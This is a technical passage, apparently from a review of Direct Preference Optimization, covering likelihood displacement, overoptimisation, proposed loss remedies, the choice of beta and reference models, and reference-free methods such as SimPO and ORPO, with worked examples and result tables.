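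For example, suppose No, Never and Yes have the vectors (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), and we train the model to prefer No to Never. Their vectors differ by (0, −1), and moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. If the probabilities were 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, they become 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. The loss has fallen because No is now about eight times as probable as Never, up from three times, but the model now answers Yes most of the time.

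Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using one-token answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and forms of Yes were among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as the lower-case "yes". Using a single prompt rules out interference between examples, and models without the initial SFT stage gave similar results. Earlier work had attributed the pattern to one of these two factors or to limited model capacity.

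For longer answers, their theory predicts more displacement when the hidden vectors of the two answers are similar. They score each pair by its centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), which is the dot product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They sorted public preference data by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell further in higher-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two texts, a measure suggested in earlier work, did not predict displacement.

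The most worrying result comes from safety training. The researchers had two instruction-tuned models each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar. Because the models already refused most of these requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other and moved probability to compliant answers, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes". Using on-policy data did not prevent this. The result matters for repeated preference training because a later stage starts from a model that already behaves fairly well.

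Later researchers have focused on the downward push on rejected answers. While the two answers share the same preceding text, the upward and downward pushes act on the same set of logits. After they diverge, the update pushes down each token of the rejected answer with no matching push up in that context. This raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, pushing down the third with one step of size 1 changes them to 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token loses probability to the first, even though the update targeted only the third. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) says this squeezing effect drains probability from all responses except the most confident one, and proposes softening the push on rejected answers.

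*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the policy already considers unlikely. DPO reduces the weight on such pairs, but often not enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to negative updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes using an existing optimisation method that favours flatter regions. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that developers can reduce squeezing without abandoning preference pairs.

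Some fall in the probability of chosen answers is normal, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that if SFT makes the reference reproduce the distribution of chosen answers exactly, the average of log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive. Any movement away from the reference therefore lowers the average log-probability of chosen answers. Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to assume the reference matches the distribution of all answers, chosen and rejected together. They add that a fall can also be desirable because the best answer may be missing from the data.

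Suppose three answers, A, B and C, lie at equal intervals along a line in the model's feature space. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the preference data rank B above C. Training that moves along this line might produce probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so that B, the chosen answer, loses probability to A. This is a good result only if A is better than B, and the preference pairs contain no information about whether it is.

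### Overoptimisation in DPO

Policies can get worse when they move too far from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC) and seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence grew.

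The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models at the same settings and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or none when trained with IPO. The researchers could not afford to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold at larger sizes.

They also fitted the win rate with a formula from earlier work on RLHF, d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't favour this formula over the quadratic in d.

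Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these usual training statistics could therefore train well past the best checkpoint. A length penalty improved the length-adjusted results but did not remove overoptimisation.

These experiments don't show that a weak reference term is the only cause of overoptimisation. RLHF overoptimises too, despite its true KL penalty. DPO can do so more directly, because its loss can move probability to unseen answers that no reward model has rated highly.

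The damage can extend to skills outside the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that DPO and IPO significantly lowered scores on tests of common sense and mathematics. A method with a separate regulariser towards the reference model preserved those scores.

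### What each remedy fixes

Besides changing the reference during training, developers can change the loss or add a term to it. The table applies the main proposals to the near and far policies from the three-answer example. A remedy for the common shift should give the far policy a larger value than the near one. The fourth column covers the other failure, in which the margin can grow without limit on a pair whose chosen answer always wins.

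| Loss or added term | Near policy | Far policy | Stops rewarding larger margins? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.640 | No | – |
| IPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.152 | Yes | One target for every pair |
| Likelihood term, −log π_θ(y_w \| x) | 0.80 | 3.51 | No | Constant pull towards imitation |
| DPO-Positive penalty | 0 | 2.30 | No | Another coefficient to tune |
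| Chi-squared loss, β = 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.637 | Yes, by clipping | A limit on rewards to set |
| Explicit KL term | 0.08 | 0.74 | Not if β is below 1 | Sampling throughout training |

**IPO.** *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as

L_IPO = (β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) − 1/2)²

The squared loss pulls the relative margin towards 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1, and lowers it if it overshoots. (Some papers use a target of 1/β.) The loss comes from an objective that maximises the probability of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the best margin is finite even when the chosen answer always wins. If the chosen answer wins 75% of comparisons, the average squared loss is lowest at a margin of 2.5 nats, while the average DPO loss is lowest at 11 nats.

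IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β in the summarisation experiments, although β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two losses. On a small puzzle-solving benchmark, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) found that DPO needed a large β to avoid overfitting, while IPO was less sensitive to it. A drawback of IPO is that a pair with one label gets the same target whether its chosen answer is slightly or far better. IPO also doesn't limit the common shift. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO too, and Song and colleagues prove that IPO can also end with an infinite KL divergence when coverage is incomplete.

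The simplest response to displacement is to add an SFT term, which rewards a high log-probability for the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, this prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more than the SFT term did, but it meant discarding most of the data. An SFT term isn't a KL penalty either. On its own, it is minimised by putting all the probability on the chosen answer. In the three-answer example, that policy is 1.20 nats from the reference, further away than the far policy.

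DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its value under the reference. That rules out the far policy without constantly pulling the model towards imitation, but it doesn't control where the rejected answer's probability goes. A policy with probabilities of 0.30, 0.0001 and 0.6999 would incur no penalty, although it is 0.39 nats from the reference and has moved nearly all the rejected answer's probability to the answer that nobody compared.

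*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a true KL penalty is too weak. Write z for the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO's implicit reward is β · log z, and the paper's method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z. The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty in the original objective. The KL divergence averages log z over the policy's answers, while this version of the chi-squared divergence averages z. An answer that has become 1,000 times as probable therefore counts for 1,000 in the chi-squared average and 6.9 in the KL average. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under χPO's objective can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 with the chi-squared term and 22,000 without it.

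The extra term also means the loss is no longer invariant to a common shift in the two log-probabilities. Halving both probabilities halves both ratios, which narrows the gap between them if the chosen answer's ratio is larger. This protection weakens when both ratios are already close to zero, because z is then negligible compared with log z. The method handles unlimited margins separately by clipping the difference in implicit rewards, which makes the loss flat beyond a set point.

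Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example where the data miss two rare answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The reference gives half its probability to a safe answer with a reward of 0.5, 1/(2n) to each rare answer, where n is the number of pairs, and the rest to a fourth answer with a reward of 0. Because neither rare answer appears in the data, the learner may guess wrongly which one is good. If it does, I calculate that for n = 10 and β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare answer 94% of the probability, and expected reward falls from the reference's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO gives the bad rare answer 26% and the safe answer 72%, for an expected reward of 0.36. DPO also shows likelihood displacement here, since the safe answer's probability drops from 50% to 6%.

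They prove that χPO can compete with any policy the data cover well, and that DPO can't do so in general at any β. Adding a likelihood term on the reference's answers to DPO doesn't solve the problem either. The proof for χPO assumes that the model can represent the best policy, and its error bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is also unclear how to find the best β from data. χPO takes little more computation than DPO, but it needs the reference's log-probability for each answer, not just the margin between them.

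The most direct remedy is to add an explicit KL penalty, as Song and colleagues do in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples new answers from the current policy, and uses log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] on those answers to estimate the KL divergence and reduce it. The new answers need no labels. If the policy had moved to the far position in the three-answer example, 96% of the samples would be the third answer, so the penalty would act directly on that answer.

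In tests on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, one pass of DPO moved a 2.8-billion-parameter model 69 nats from the reference. HyPO moved it 49 nats and had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, of 50.5% compared with 44.4% for DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 27 nats with HyPO and 45 with DPO, and the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%. That gain in quality is less certain because there were three runs per method, with a spread of about 2.5 points. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes.

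The researchers then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general conversations. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of another model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

An explicit KL term limits the policy's total distance from the reference model, but it doesn't necessarily stop the margin from growing. Reducing a rejected answer's probability to zero adds only a finite amount of KL, and if β is below 1, the last reductions still lower the DPO loss by more than they raise the penalty. HyPO also loses part of DPO's main practical advantage, because the policy has to generate text throughout training. It still needs no reward model or value network, but its win rates on summaries remained below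 published results for PPO.

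## How strong the anchor should be, and which model should provide it

Developers who keep the ordinary DPO loss can still control the anchor by choosing β and the reference model. The two settings interact, because the choice of reference matters less when the anchor is weak, and a good reference can justify a stronger anchor.

### What β asks of the margin

DPO's implicit probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). For this to reach 95%, β times the relative margin must equal log 19, or 2.94. The table gives the relative margin needed at several values of β, and the average change per token if both answers have 200 tokens.

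| β | Relative margin for 95% (nats) | Average change per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 294 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 589 | 1.47 |

At β = 0.1, the policy could reach 95% on a pair by making each token of the chosen answer about 8% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 7% less probable. At β = 0.01, each token's probability would have to change by a factor of about two, which is impossible for tokens in the chosen answer that already have a probability above one half. A chosen answer of 200 tokens with a log-probability of −139 can gain at most 139 nats, so the rejected answer would have to lose at least 155. A small β therefore lets training push rejected answers down a long way, though training usually stops long before most pairs reach 95%.

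A small β also keeps the weight on each pair close to 0.5. After a relative margin of 29 nats, the weight is 0.05 at β = 0.1 but still 0.43 at β = 0.01. When β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) is close to zero, the loss is approximately

0.693 − β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)/2

As β approaches zero, the reference margin becomes an added constant with no effect on the gradient, and DPO turns into the unlikelihood training that produced meaningless summaries for Rafailov and colleagues. With a large β, a pair's influence fades after a small improvement. The best value lies in between and has to be found by experiment.

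### Experiments with β

Zephyr and Tulu 2, two widely copied open recipes, both used β = 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested whether a weaker anchor would do better. They started from the SFT versions of the same two 7-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral and the other on Llama 2, and trained them for up to three passes over UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 pairs in which the chosen answer is the one GPT-4 scored higher. The table gives the models' length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and two measures of ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. "Policy" is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. "Reward" is the share in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward.

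| β | Mistral: win rate | Policy | Reward | Tulu 2: win rate | Policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | – | 8.5% | 43.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 74.4% | 10.0% | 48.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 74.6% | 10.5% | 53.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 75.1% | 7.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | 76.6% | Collapsed | 68.0% | 75.0% |

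Tulu 2 and Mistral both did best with a much weaker anchor than usual, and both got worse just below their best value. Tulu 2 did best at an anchor strength of 0.02, fell below its starting point at 0.01, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. The exact optimum is uncertain because a win rate near 15% on about 800 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points. Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are therefore indistinguishable, but its fall at 0.005 is hard to attribute to chance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best at 0.02 and collapsed at 0.001, although its scores between those values rose and fell with no clear pattern.

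*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found the same trade-off. Lower values of β gave DPO better results on average but more variation between runs, and the paper settled on 0.05 as the best balance. A developer who can do only one run has good reason to choose a higher β than one who can try five values and keep the best.

The implicit reward ranks about three quarters of the pairs correctly at every β, while the policy's own probabilities rank fewer than half of them correctly at β = 0.1. They differ this much because the reference margin is often very negative. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured an average margin of −38.6 nats on UltraFeedback pairs with a 10.7-billion-parameter SFT model. On a pair with that margin, a policy could improve on the reference by 29 nats, which gives a 95% implicit preference for the chosen answer at β = 0.1, and still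 assign the rejected answer a log-probability 9.6 nats higher than the chosen one.

However, better ranking does not guarantee better text. The policies at β = 0.005 had the highest accuracy in the table but gave poor or useless answers. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason by comparing individual tokens. Most of the large changes in probability were in a small group of tokens, and the changes grew as β shrank. Among common tokens, the marker that ends an answer lost the most probability. Answers from the Mistral model grew from an average of 205 tokens before DPO to 359 at β = 0.01. In the most extreme cases, a token's log-probability fell by an average of 10 nats, which makes it about 22,000 times less probable. A term that adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer can't prevent such changes, because one large fall can give the same total as many small ones.

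### Stronger and better-aligned references

The reference is usually the starting checkpoint, the model that training should improve on, so using a better model might raise the standard. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which won 20.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which won 34.4%. The table gives the best win rate for each combination, with the β that produced it.

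| Model in training | Its own SFT model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% (β = 0.01) | 20.3% (β = 1) | 15.4% (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5% (β = 0.02) | 7.9% (β = 1) | 11.2% (β = 1) |

The researchers conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. Mistral 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 share a base model, while Tulu 2 descends from an earlier generation of Llama. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 always scored lower after training than before, and it collapsed at β = 0.1 and below. The reference and the trained model can use different tokenisers, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do, because DPO needs only each answer's total log-probability.

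Four combinations are weak support for a general rule. Tulu 2's gain from the Llama reference is 0.7 points, which is within sampling error, so the positive evidence comes mainly from one pair of Mistral models. The researchers had no way to measure similarity in advance, and they note that the KL divergence between two models is hard to estimate.

Larger values of β probably work best when the reference differs from the starting checkpoint because the relative margins then no longer start at zero. With a large β, the weight on a pair is close to 1 when the policy's margin is below the reference's and close to 0 when it is above. Training raises low margins to the reference's level and then largely stops, so the policy copies the reference's preferences. At β = 10, this raised Mistral 7B from 7.6% to 18.7%. Its best result was still slightly below the reference's own score, so the procedure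 mainly helps when the reference is unsuitable for deployment, for example because it is too large.

Kim and colleagues had earlier run a preliminary test on two 7-billion-parameter models, also with UltraFeedback. They compared three references: the starting model, a 70-billion-parameter model called SOLAR-0-70B, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Intel already trained with DPO. The scores are averages over four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

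| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | SOLAR-0-70B | Intel 7B, already aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | 65.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 66.1 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The aligned 7B reference beat the 70B one both times. Kim and colleagues explain this by treating the reference margin as a lower bound that training encourages the policy to exceed, with an aligned model setting a higher bound. "Bound" is too strong, because nothing in the loss guarantees that the policy will exceed the reference on any particular pair. The test also doesn't separate the effect of prior alignment from that of similarity to the models in training, since a 7B model may have more in common with them than a model ten times the size. All four tests score the log-probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't show whether the models wrote better text.

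### References that have already seen the data

Public models often come without a full list of their training data, so a developer may unknowingly choose a reference that was already trained on the same preference pairs. Kim and colleagues warn against using such a model. Their 10.7-billion-parameter model had an average margin of −38.6 nats on the UltraFeedback pairs before any preference training and +84.4 after training on them, which they take as a sign of overfitting. If the earlier version were the policy and the later one the reference, the average relative margin would start at about −123 nats. At β = 0.1, a pair with that relative margin has a weight above 0.99999, and it would keep almost all of that weight until training had raised its margin by about 100 nats.

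Pre-DPO, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses such a reference on purpose. It trains a model with DPO or with SimPO, a method that needs no reference, then trains again from the original checkpoint with the finished model as a "guiding" reference. The guiding reference has large positive margins on pairs that the earlier run learned easily and small or negative ones on pairs that it failed to learn. Suppose the policy's margin is −5 on two pairs, and the guiding reference's margins are +40 and −10. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.38, so the pair that the earlier run learned gets more than twice the weight from the start. This may help if the other pair is mislabelled, but it would be a mistake if that pair is correctly labelled but hard to learn.

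Pan and colleagues tested whether prior exposure to the data helps or hurts a guiding reference. They split a dataset in half, trained a reference on each half, and used both references on both halves. On AlpacaEval 2, a reference worked better on the half it had already seen. This is more direct evidence than the warning from Kim and colleagues, who measured the margins but did not train a policy against the overfitted reference. However, the result comes from only one benchmark, which scores the quality of chat answers and may miss other effects of overfitting.

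Pre-DPO improved on both DPO and SimPO, and Pan and colleagues report that it stayed ahead when every method had the same computing budget. That comparison matters because producing the guiding reference takes an extra training run. An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues found less benefit. They took their best DPO-trained Mistral model, which had a win rate of 16.2%, as the reference for a new run from the original SFT checkpoint. The new model reached 16.8% at β = 1, a gain within sampling error, and only 14.8% to 15.2% at the four other values they tried.

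### Several references at once

If different models have different strengths, a developer might want to use several as references together. Multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO) merges them into a single reference by taking a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities they give to an answer. The model that gives an answer the lowest probability largely determines this mean. For example, if two equally weighted references give an answer log-probabilities of −100 and −140, the merged value is about −139.3. The model with the most influence may therefore differ between the chosen and rejected answers. A simpler alternative is to compute a separate DPO loss for each reference and take a weighted average.

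*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) compares ways of setting the weights. The original scheme gives more weight to the references with the largest margins on a pair, in either direction, and calculates the weights from the same pair that the model is about to train on. The researchers thought this was likely to cause overfitting, so they tried alternatives such as weighting references by their accuracy on held-out pairs. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their new schemes beat the original one, but on a safety dataset, ordinary DPO beat every multi-reference method when it used any one of six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, one multi-reference variant came out slightly ahead, and several others failed with numerical errors within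 a few steps.

Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that conflicting pulls from several references obscure the signal in the data, and that the choice of model matters little because a reference mainly keeps the text coherent. That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose results depended heavily on the reference. But Wu and Echarghaoui trained on only 5,000 pairs and measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly. They did not judge the text it wrote, and the β experiments showed that policies with better rankings can write worse answers. The study is a good reason to try one reference before several, but weak evidence that the choice of reference matters little.

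### Aligning before or after distillation

Small models are often made by distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model. Developers then commonly run preference training on the small model, using that same model as the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues for preference training before distillation, because distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and drop rare behaviour, some of which may be desirable.

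Suppose a good answer has a reward 1 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer by e¹⁰. If the reference gives it a probability of e⁻¹⁰, its final probability is about one half. If distillation has cut the reference probability to e⁻³⁰, the final probability is only e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. At β = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and the answer would recover fully even from e⁻³⁰. A weak anchor can therefore, in principle, recover answers that the reference makes very unlikely, but only if the training data include them, which they probably won't when the preference pairs come from the distilled model itself.

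Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's gradient almost vanishes on pairs whose chosen answer is very unlikely under the reference. That holds once the policy gives the two answers similar probabilities, but not at the start of ordinary training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5.

They first tested the idea on points in a plane, where eight clusters each stood for a kind of behaviour and the reward favoured one of them. The larger model had six components and its distilled version had three or four. Over 20 random seeds, aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than the reverse order, both with DPO and with two reinforcement learning methods. They then repeated the comparison with small SmolLM2 language models, aligning either a 360-million-parameter model before distillation or a 135-million-parameter one after it. Aligning first again gave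 higher rewards, although with DPO the other order preserved slightly more variety.

This second experiment does not isolate the effect of missing behaviour, since one of the two aligned models was also nearly three times as large. Its target was not rare either. The reward favoured text to which a third model assigned high probability, and that model was trained on the 360-million-parameter model's own output, sampled to favour its most probable text. The case for aligning first therefore rests more on the formula and the plane experiment than on the language-model results.

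### When the reference favours the worse answer

Even a well-chosen reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability on many pairs. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call these pairs "pessimistic" and argue that DPO handles them badly. Suppose β = 1 and the reference margin is −3. When the policy's margin reaches −1, the relative margin is +2 and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.119, but the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. The researchers call this early loss of weight "premature satisfaction".

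Their remedy replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative, so the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)))

The method is called Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO for short. Song and colleagues also used the name HyPO for their method with an explicit KL term. One line of the paper defines β as the inverse of the KL coefficient, but the loss uses β in the usual DPO sense. The table compares the weights for the pair in the example.

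| Policy margin Δ_θ | DPO weight | Hybrid-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |

Premature satisfaction is worse when β is larger. For a pair with the average reference margin that Kim and colleagues measured, −38.6 nats, the DPO weight has fallen to 0.02 at β = 0.1 by the time the policy gives both answers equal probability, but only to 0.40 at β = 0.01. The problem is severe at the traditional setting of 0.1 and mild, on a typical pair, at the smaller values that did best in the β experiments. Avoiding it may account for part of the benefit of a small β.

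A better reference model reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues measured the margins of three versions of Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback training data. Even with the version already trained on preferences with SimPO, about 45% of the pairs were pessimistic.

That figure partly reflects the length of the answers. If a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and a rejected one of 150 tokens has −90, the margin is −10, even though the chosen answer is more probable per token (−0.5 against −0.6). The researchers did not adjust the margins for length. SimPO trains a model to rank answers by their average log-probability per token, and a count based on that average would measure more fairly what the aligned reference had learned.

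In the most controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using β = 0.01 and otherwise identical settings. The Hybrid-DPO model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for the DPO model, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model's. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-adjusted win rate was 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO and 26.1% for DPO with an added SFT term.

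The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts an extra 10 nats from every relative margin. This version reached 34.7% on the same benchmark, so replacing negative margins accounts for less than half of the total gain of 10.4 points. The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the better reference alone.

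Hybrid-DPO is riskier than DPO when labels are wrong. A negative reference margin may mean that either the reference model or the labeller was wrong. DPO reduces the weight on such a pair as soon as the policy moves towards the label, while Hybrid-DPO starts with a higher weight and keeps it for longer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify severe label noise.

### Training without a reference

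If the reference misleads training on almost half the pairs, a developer might prefer to do without one. Supporters of reference-free methods also object that DPO trains a ratio between two models, whereas a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. *ConfPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO, makes this argument and adds that SimPO clearly beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, while many other variants of DPO had no consistent advantage.

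*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives SimPO's loss as

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length replaces part of what the reference did, because a reference's log-probabilities also fall with length, and subtracting them removes some of the advantage of short answers. The constant γ sets a target margin. Subtracting it is like having a reference with the same margin on every pair, so the loss keeps the idea of a required improvement but no longer adapts it to the pair.

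*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* recommends a β of 1 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2 for SimPO. With β = 1.5, the earlier pair of answers, whose average log-probabilities are −0.5 and −0.6 per token, gives a value of 0.15 − 1.2 = −1.05 inside the sigmoid and a weight of 0.74. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but the gap would have to grow from 0.1 to 0.8 nats per token to meet the target. These values of β look far larger than DPO's only because SimPO divides the log-probability by length. For an answer of 200 tokens, a β of 1.5 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.0075, which is close to DPO's best setting in the Mistral experiment.

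ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, goes further and merges SFT with preference training:

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_w) + λ · L_OR(y_w, y_l)

L_OR rewards higher odds for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). λ sets the strength of this preference term. No separate SFT stage supplies a reference, and constant training to imitate the chosen answers provides the stability that a reference otherwise would. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that the odds-ratio score, unlike DPO's, does not follow directly from a reinforcement learning objective, and includes it because it works in practice.

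Older methods also needed substitutes for the reference model. In their survey, Liu, Fang and colleagues describe SLiC-HF and RRHF, two losses that compare the policy's own log-probabilities and add a supervised term on a good answer.

A substitute for the reference is necessary because, without one, the DPO loss contains nothing that favours fluent text. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO with the reference margin set to zero has the same optimum as maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. At that optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β), as if the reference gave every possible string of tokens the same probability. With 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, a sensible answer would need a reward about 2,300β higher than gibberish to be as probable as all the gibberish combined. In practice, training never comes near this optimum, but that is because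 it starts from a competent model and stops early.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B with this bare loss. It scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.3% for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, about twice the length of DPO's. The best β was 100. With β that large, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once the chosen answer leads by 0.03 nats, so the pair has little further effect on training almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. The researchers attribute the large β to the benefits of higher entropy, but this rapid drop in weight could explain it equally well. Another variant used the SFT model's probability for the answer without its prompt as the reference. It scored 13.6%, slightly better than using no reference, though the difference is within sampling error.

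Removing the reference saves little memory or computation when the developer has precomputed its log-probabilities.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

ORPO's early reputation came partly from beating Zephyr, which used DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that their DPO model with β = 0.01 scored 16.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.7% for ORPO in a comparable setting and 13.4% for Zephyr. Tuning β reversed the ranking, which shows that the original comparison was unfair to DPO. But the new comparison favours DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried five values of β and picked the best on the test itself, whereas ORPO's score came from a public leaderboard. Their study did not test SimPO.

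Yuan and colleagues treated the two sides more equally. They gave every method they reproduced the same choice of two learning rates and tried two values of β for each: 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, and 2 and 10 for SimPO. For answers of 200 tokens, SimPO's values correspond to 0.01 and 0.05 per nat, so the ranges are similar. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

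| Starting model | DPO: win rate | SimPO: win rate | DPO: six tests | SimPO: six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 22.6% | 27.3% | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 24.3% | 30.7% | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 63.3 | 61.4 |

SimPO won by three to six points on the chat benchmark in all four cases. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO led on the length-adjusted measure, but DPO led on the unadjusted measure and on a second benchmark.

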